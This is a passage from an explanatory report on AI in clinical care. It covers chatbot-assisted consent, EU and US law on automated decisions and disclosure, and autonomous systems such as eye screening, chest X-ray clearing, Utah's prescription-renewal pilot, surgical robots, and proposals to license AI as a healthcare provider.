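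Trials with real patients are more encouraging about how well chatbots inform them. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Patients who could question GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood its risks better than those who had the usual talk with a physician. Men who used ChatGPT before a vasectomy appointment needed 7.7 minutes with the doctor, compared with 10.6 for those who didn't, and doctors rated their understanding higher. In a trial of knee replacement, patients who had ChatGPT's help were less anxious after giving consent. Neither patients nor staff could be blinded to the chatbot, and knowing about it may have influenced ratings of understanding and anxiety.

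In the vasectomy trial, the chatbot prepared patients to see a doctor rather than replacing one. The closest thing to replacement was a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale, Mills and Costello, 2024), in which 86 laypeople and medical staff, none of them awaiting the operation, discussed a tonsillectomy with ChatGPT-4. According to Dababneh and colleagues, 71% felt informed enough to decide, but only 57% felt respected.

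Accuracy was uneven in the older models that most of these studies used. In a study of spinal surgery that Dababneh and colleagues include, ChatGPT's answers covered only 48% of the content of the standard consent form, and 1.3% of the answers contained serious medical errors. Newer models probably do better. Simplifying a form can also weaken it. Koliou and colleagues report that when researchers had a language model edit Korean consent forms for liver surgery, the text became easier to read but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower.

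Better models could fix errors and omissions, but capacity and free choice are harder for a machine to judge. Koliou and colleagues point out that a patient who correctly repeats the risks back to a chatbot may still lack capacity or be under pressure. A nurse in the room might notice that the patient's son answers every question for him. A machine might learn to detect some of these signs, but there is no good evidence yet that it can do so reliably.

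The law is also an obstacle to machines obtaining consent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2017 that a surgeon must personally give the patient the information needed for consent, although legislators later let doctors delegate this to other qualified practitioners. In the UK, *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, written for colorectal surgeons, finds no legal precedent for AI obtaining consent and says that surgeons can't delegate their duties to it. For now, the most defensible arrangement is for a machine to explain and answer questions in advance, and for a clinician to use the time saved to find out what the patient understands and wants.

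### Current law on notice and automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision uses health data, it generally needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The consent requirement can therefore keep a clinician involved, but a patient who consents can also allow the decision to be made without one. Even then, the patient can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

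A hospital can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having a doctor sign off on an automated decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a medical risk score that a doctor approves without considering it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it helps few patients. Giorgetti and colleagues note that it covers the AI's role in a decision rather than how the system reached its output, and that it excludes AI in medical devices. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. That covers a consent chatbot but not a sepsis alert that only nurses see. Italy goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial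 Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

Some US states have passed disclosure laws instead of waiting for the courts. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients and to explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, which gives facilities a reason to keep one in the loop. Texas's broader law, in force since January 2026, has no such exemption. Providers must tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment, no later than the day care begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

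### Emergencies and patients who cannot decide

Sepsis can make a patient confused. If Mr. Doyle no longer knows where he is by three in the morning, he may be unable to consent. US law treats an emergency as an exception to the duty to disclose. UK guidance lets doctors give immediately necessary treatment to a patient who lacks capacity and whose wishes they can't establish. Even when treatment is urgent, doctors must let a patient who can still decide do so.

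When there is more time, somebody else decides. In the US, this is usually a relative or a person the patient has appointed. In England, staff must act in the patient's best interests, taking account of his known wishes, unless he has given someone legal authority to decide or has validly refused the treatment in advance. A parent usually decides for a child. Koliou and colleagues would let AI help explain the options to these people, but not determine whether a patient has capacity or who may decide for him.

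The consent argument for involving a clinician is therefore weakest when waiting for one is most dangerous. If Mr. Doyle can't talk with anyone, the lack of a conversation is no reason to stop software from starting his antibiotics. But his earlier wishes still count, so there is reason to ask about them before the operation.

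## Medical systems that act without a clinician's approval

Software already decides some medical cases without a clinician approving each one, but those cases are very different from Mr. Doyle's. It screens the eyes of people with diabetes and clears normal chest X-rays, and Utah is testing whether it can renew prescriptions. Each of these uses needs something else to do what a clinician's approval was supposed to do.

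### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a patient notices. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result and the patient goes to a specialist.

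The system is for adults aged 22 and over who haven't been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease. Clinics shouldn't use it for pregnant patients, whose disease can progress quickly, for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, or for anyone who has had laser treatment or injections in the eye. These exclusions settle in advance much of what a clinician would otherwise have to judge, because they remove the people for whom being wrongly told to come back in a year would be most dangerous.

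The FDA relied on a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. An expert reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had disease that needed a referral. The software detected 173 of them and wrongly referred 65 of the other 621 people. Its sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 90% exceeded the minimums set beforehand, which were 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

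A later trial tested whether autonomous AI gets more people examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, only 64% went on to see a specialist, although all of them had that option.

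The manufacturer has said it carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as labelled. A doctor who ignored a referral would still be responsible for that. Texas requires providers to tell patients about the AI, but many states don't.

Rival systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS, now have FDA clearance too, and Medicare pays for this kind of screening. Adoption was slow at first. Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 US insurance claims for such screening up to mid-2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes.

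### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. It may issue a report by itself only when it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated what would happen if software cleared chest X-rays without a clinician's approval, using X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software would have cleared 120 of the normal ones (28%) and 10 of the abnormal ones, including one of the 617 that were critical.

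The software identified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original radiology reports. But of the 130 X-rays it would have reported as normal, 10 (about 8%) were abnormal. Most patients in this sample had abnormal X-rays, so in a clinic that mainly X-rays healthy people, a smaller share of the software's normal reports should be wrong, and it should save more work. The study used old images, so it can't show how autonomous reports would have affected patients' care.

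The doctor who ordered the X-ray is a further safeguard. If her patient is coughing blood and the report is normal, she can order a CT scan. She may be less likely to order one if she thinks a radiologist has seen the image, which is a good reason to mark automated reports clearly. The EU's notice rule doesn't clearly cover the patient, who never interacts with the software. A patient harmed by a missed finding would have to claim against the hospital or the software's maker, and the EU's new liability rules make claims against the maker easier only for newer products.

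### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah lets companies test AI under a temporary exemption from state rules. In January 2026 it launched a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI questions patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. About seven months later, doctors were still reviewing every request, but the pilot is meant to end up letting the AI prescribe without a doctor's oversight. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, described it as the first US pilot to allow this.

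The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the AI can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and Doctronic excluded injectable drugs for safety. Prescriptions that the AI won't renew go to a physician. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor.

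In Doctronic's Utah pilot of AI prescription refills, a physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, Healthesystems reports that physicians review every renewal afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only a 10% sample, which would leave about 900 of those patients with no review. The last stage uses random checks.

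Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months. Converted to 100 requests, they come out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | First physician agreed |
| Renew | 4 | First physician wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI |
| Renew | 2 | Neither physician agreed |
| Escalate | 19 | Escalation was appropriate |
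| Escalate | 9 | Escalation was overly cautious |

The headline figure was that at least one physician supported 97% of the AI's renewals. The first physician supported 91%, and a second reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise the figure. A second review of the renewals the first physician approved might have revealed some disagreements. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

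Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more of the requests it was too cautious about. No setting will approve only those nine requests, so the company would have to measure how many more renewals the system would wrongly approve.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The lack of serious incidents at this stage is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because a clinician authorised every prescription. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two stages came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still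 be about 1 in 400.

Before the pilot, the company had compared its AI with clinicians in urgent-care telehealth. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the two reached the same diagnosis in four out of five cases and that their treatment plans were consistent 99% of the time. Those cases were new complaints, whereas the danger in a renewal is usually that something has changed since the first prescription. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, gives the example of a patient whose kidneys have recently got worse. The patient may not know this, but a blood test in his doctor's records would show it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to those records, and compared this with how much doctors usually know when they renew a prescription.

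Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the AI prescribing pilot only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state kept it going because physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That reason will no longer apply once the later stages begin. The board and the state have since formed a working group.

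*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance and that Utah is considering shared liability. While a practitioner authorises each renewal, an injured patient could still sue that practitioner, so the insurance will matter more once renewals no longer need that approval. Patients make their requests to the AI, so they know it is involved. They also need to know whether a doctor will look at the request, which changes from one stage to the next.

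Two other Utah pilots are similar. Nolla Health's system chooses acne treatments only from a fixed list of creams and gels and refers uncertain cases to physicians. August AI's system renews existing prescriptions.

### Robots that operate on animal tissue

Surgical robots have been most autonomous in laboratory experiments. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot had stitched together the cut ends of the small intestine in living pigs, with a person approving its plan. In 2025, Kim and colleagues, also at Johns Hopkins, described a robot that learned from recordings of surgery. It carried out 17 steps of gallbladder removal, including placing clips and cutting between them, on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. It succeeded on all eight without human help and corrected its own mistakes.

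Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. Organs from dead animals also don't bleed or move with breathing. As of December 2026, neither robot appears to have operated on a living person by itself, so no one has had to settle who would pay for an injury or what a patient would have to be told. Lee and colleagues (2024) classified 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared, and 42 only assisted a surgeon who stayed in control throughout.

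### A licence for the machine

Utah's exemptions are temporary and apply to one company at a time. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has proposed a permanent alternative. Its model bill for US states, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies to deliver care through AI, as a new type of healthcare provider. The highest level of licence would allow the AI to diagnose, treat and prescribe without human supervision of each case, even in critical conditions. The AI could not prescribe controlled drugs.

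A company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence once it swore that it met the requirements. That licence would last up to 90 days, or until the state decided. To earn a full licence, the AI would have to match or exceed the safety and accuracy of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty.

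This standard is sensible as a minimum but doesn't account for scale. A careful doctor's mistake harms her own patients, while an AI with the same error rate may repeat a mistake with every similar patient in the state before anyone notices. The bill suggests insurance of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, which would cover three full claims, though it also directs companies to consider how many patients they treat.

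Patients would have to acknowledge that they were receiving care from an AI without routine human oversight and that they could see a human clinician instead. During the provisional period, they would also learn that the law may limit their compensation for pain and suffering. This limit would not apply to financial losses or gross negligence.

The record-keeping rules could make claims harder to prove. Companies would have to insure against claims for the whole period in which a patient can sue, plus a year, but would have to keep a copy of each version of the AI's decision logic for only two years. General-purpose language models supplied by another company would be exempt from the copying requirement. In a state that gives patients three years to sue, a patient could sue an insured company that no longer has a record of how its AI reached the decision.

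The bill also differs from the eye-screening and renewal schemes in its treatment of the sickest patients. The state could limit a new service to certain areas or numbers of patients, but a patient with a life-threatening or terminal illness could use it despite those limits if a doctor referred them. The argument for this exception is that these patients may have no human doctor available and may have the most to gain, but mistakes in their care are also the hardest to correct.

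Cicero argues more generally that the shortage of clinicians already harms people, and that patients will use AI anyway, through uninsured and unregulated consumer apps. This is a serious argument for some kind of licence, but it gives weaker support to two of the bill's provisions. One presumes a service to be authorised until somebody identifies a specific risk, and the other requires two-thirds of an advisory board to approve any significant new restriction. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, but neither passed.

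### The American Medical Association's objection

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea of AI as a provider. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted to the AMA in March, called for model legislation to stop medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Pierce reports that the policy the AMA adopted in June requires AI used for diagnosis or prescribing to work within a physician-led team. In November the AMA added a further policy, which it summarized as "Not AI" in the title of *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

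The AMA doesn't object to every kind of authorisation. Its October framework defines "licensure" as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's author, Azra Bihorac, argues that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Under the Cicero bill, the licence binds a company, and the physician it names as medical director isn't automatically liable for what the AI does.

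The two kinds of licence may be more alike in practice than they sound, because the Cicero bill also confines each AI to the tasks it has been validated for. They differ more over who supervises. The bill would stop existing medical boards from restricting the use of licensed AI, while the AMA wants physicians in charge. Both sides have interests at stake, since physicians would face a new competitor and the damages cap would save AI companies money. Nurses also oppose the bill, according to *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents some of them. A federal office might resolve the dispute. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, a researcher named Bergman proposes one that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard and charge developers for certification.

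### What took the clinician's place

Liability and consent don't require a clinician to approve every case. Liability needs someone whom a patient can sue and who can pay, and an insured company can fill that role. But an insurance policy doesn't show that a court would place the whole loss on the company, or that the cover would be enough if one fault injured hundreds of people.

Prescription renewal and eye screening raise less difficult questions about consent because clinicians still have the difficult conversations. A patient renewing a blood-pressure drug should have discussed its risks with whoever first prescribed it, and a patient with an abnormal eye test can discuss treatment with the specialist. The AI handles a step that gives the patient little to weigh up, so a short notice may be enough. Under the Cicero bill, fully autonomous treatment would involve no such conversation,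 before or after, unless the AI held it.

The systems that come closest to working alone share features that make it easier to do without a clinician's approval. The systems in the last two rows of the table below lack some of these features.

| System | Is the task narrow? | Can someone check the result? | Can an error be put right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Yes, one disease | Yes, from the stored photographs | Usually, at the next test |
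| Normal chest X-rays | Yes, one kind of report | Yes, from the stored image | Often, but not if it delays a cancer diagnosis too long |
| Prescription renewal | Yes, listed drugs already in use | Yes, from the patient's answers and records | Usually, by stopping or restarting the drug |
| Gallbladder surgery | Yes, a fixed series of steps | Yes, on camera | Not always, because a surgeon may be unable to fully repair a wrongly cut duct |
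| Antibiotics for Mr. Doyle | No, his signs have several possible causes | Not for hours or days, and sometimes never | An unnecessary dose usually does little harm, but nobody can give back lost hours |

When the eye, X-ray and renewal systems are uncertain, they can also safely pass the case to a person to deal with later. A few days' wait for an eye specialist rarely matters, and a patient can ask for a renewal before his tablets run out. But if software is uncertain about Mr. Doyle while the only doctor is in the operating theatre, passing the case on means waiting, which may be the most dangerous choice. Ordering his blood tests is less risky because the task is narrow, a doctor can check the results, and an unnecessary test does him little harm beyond a needle prick.
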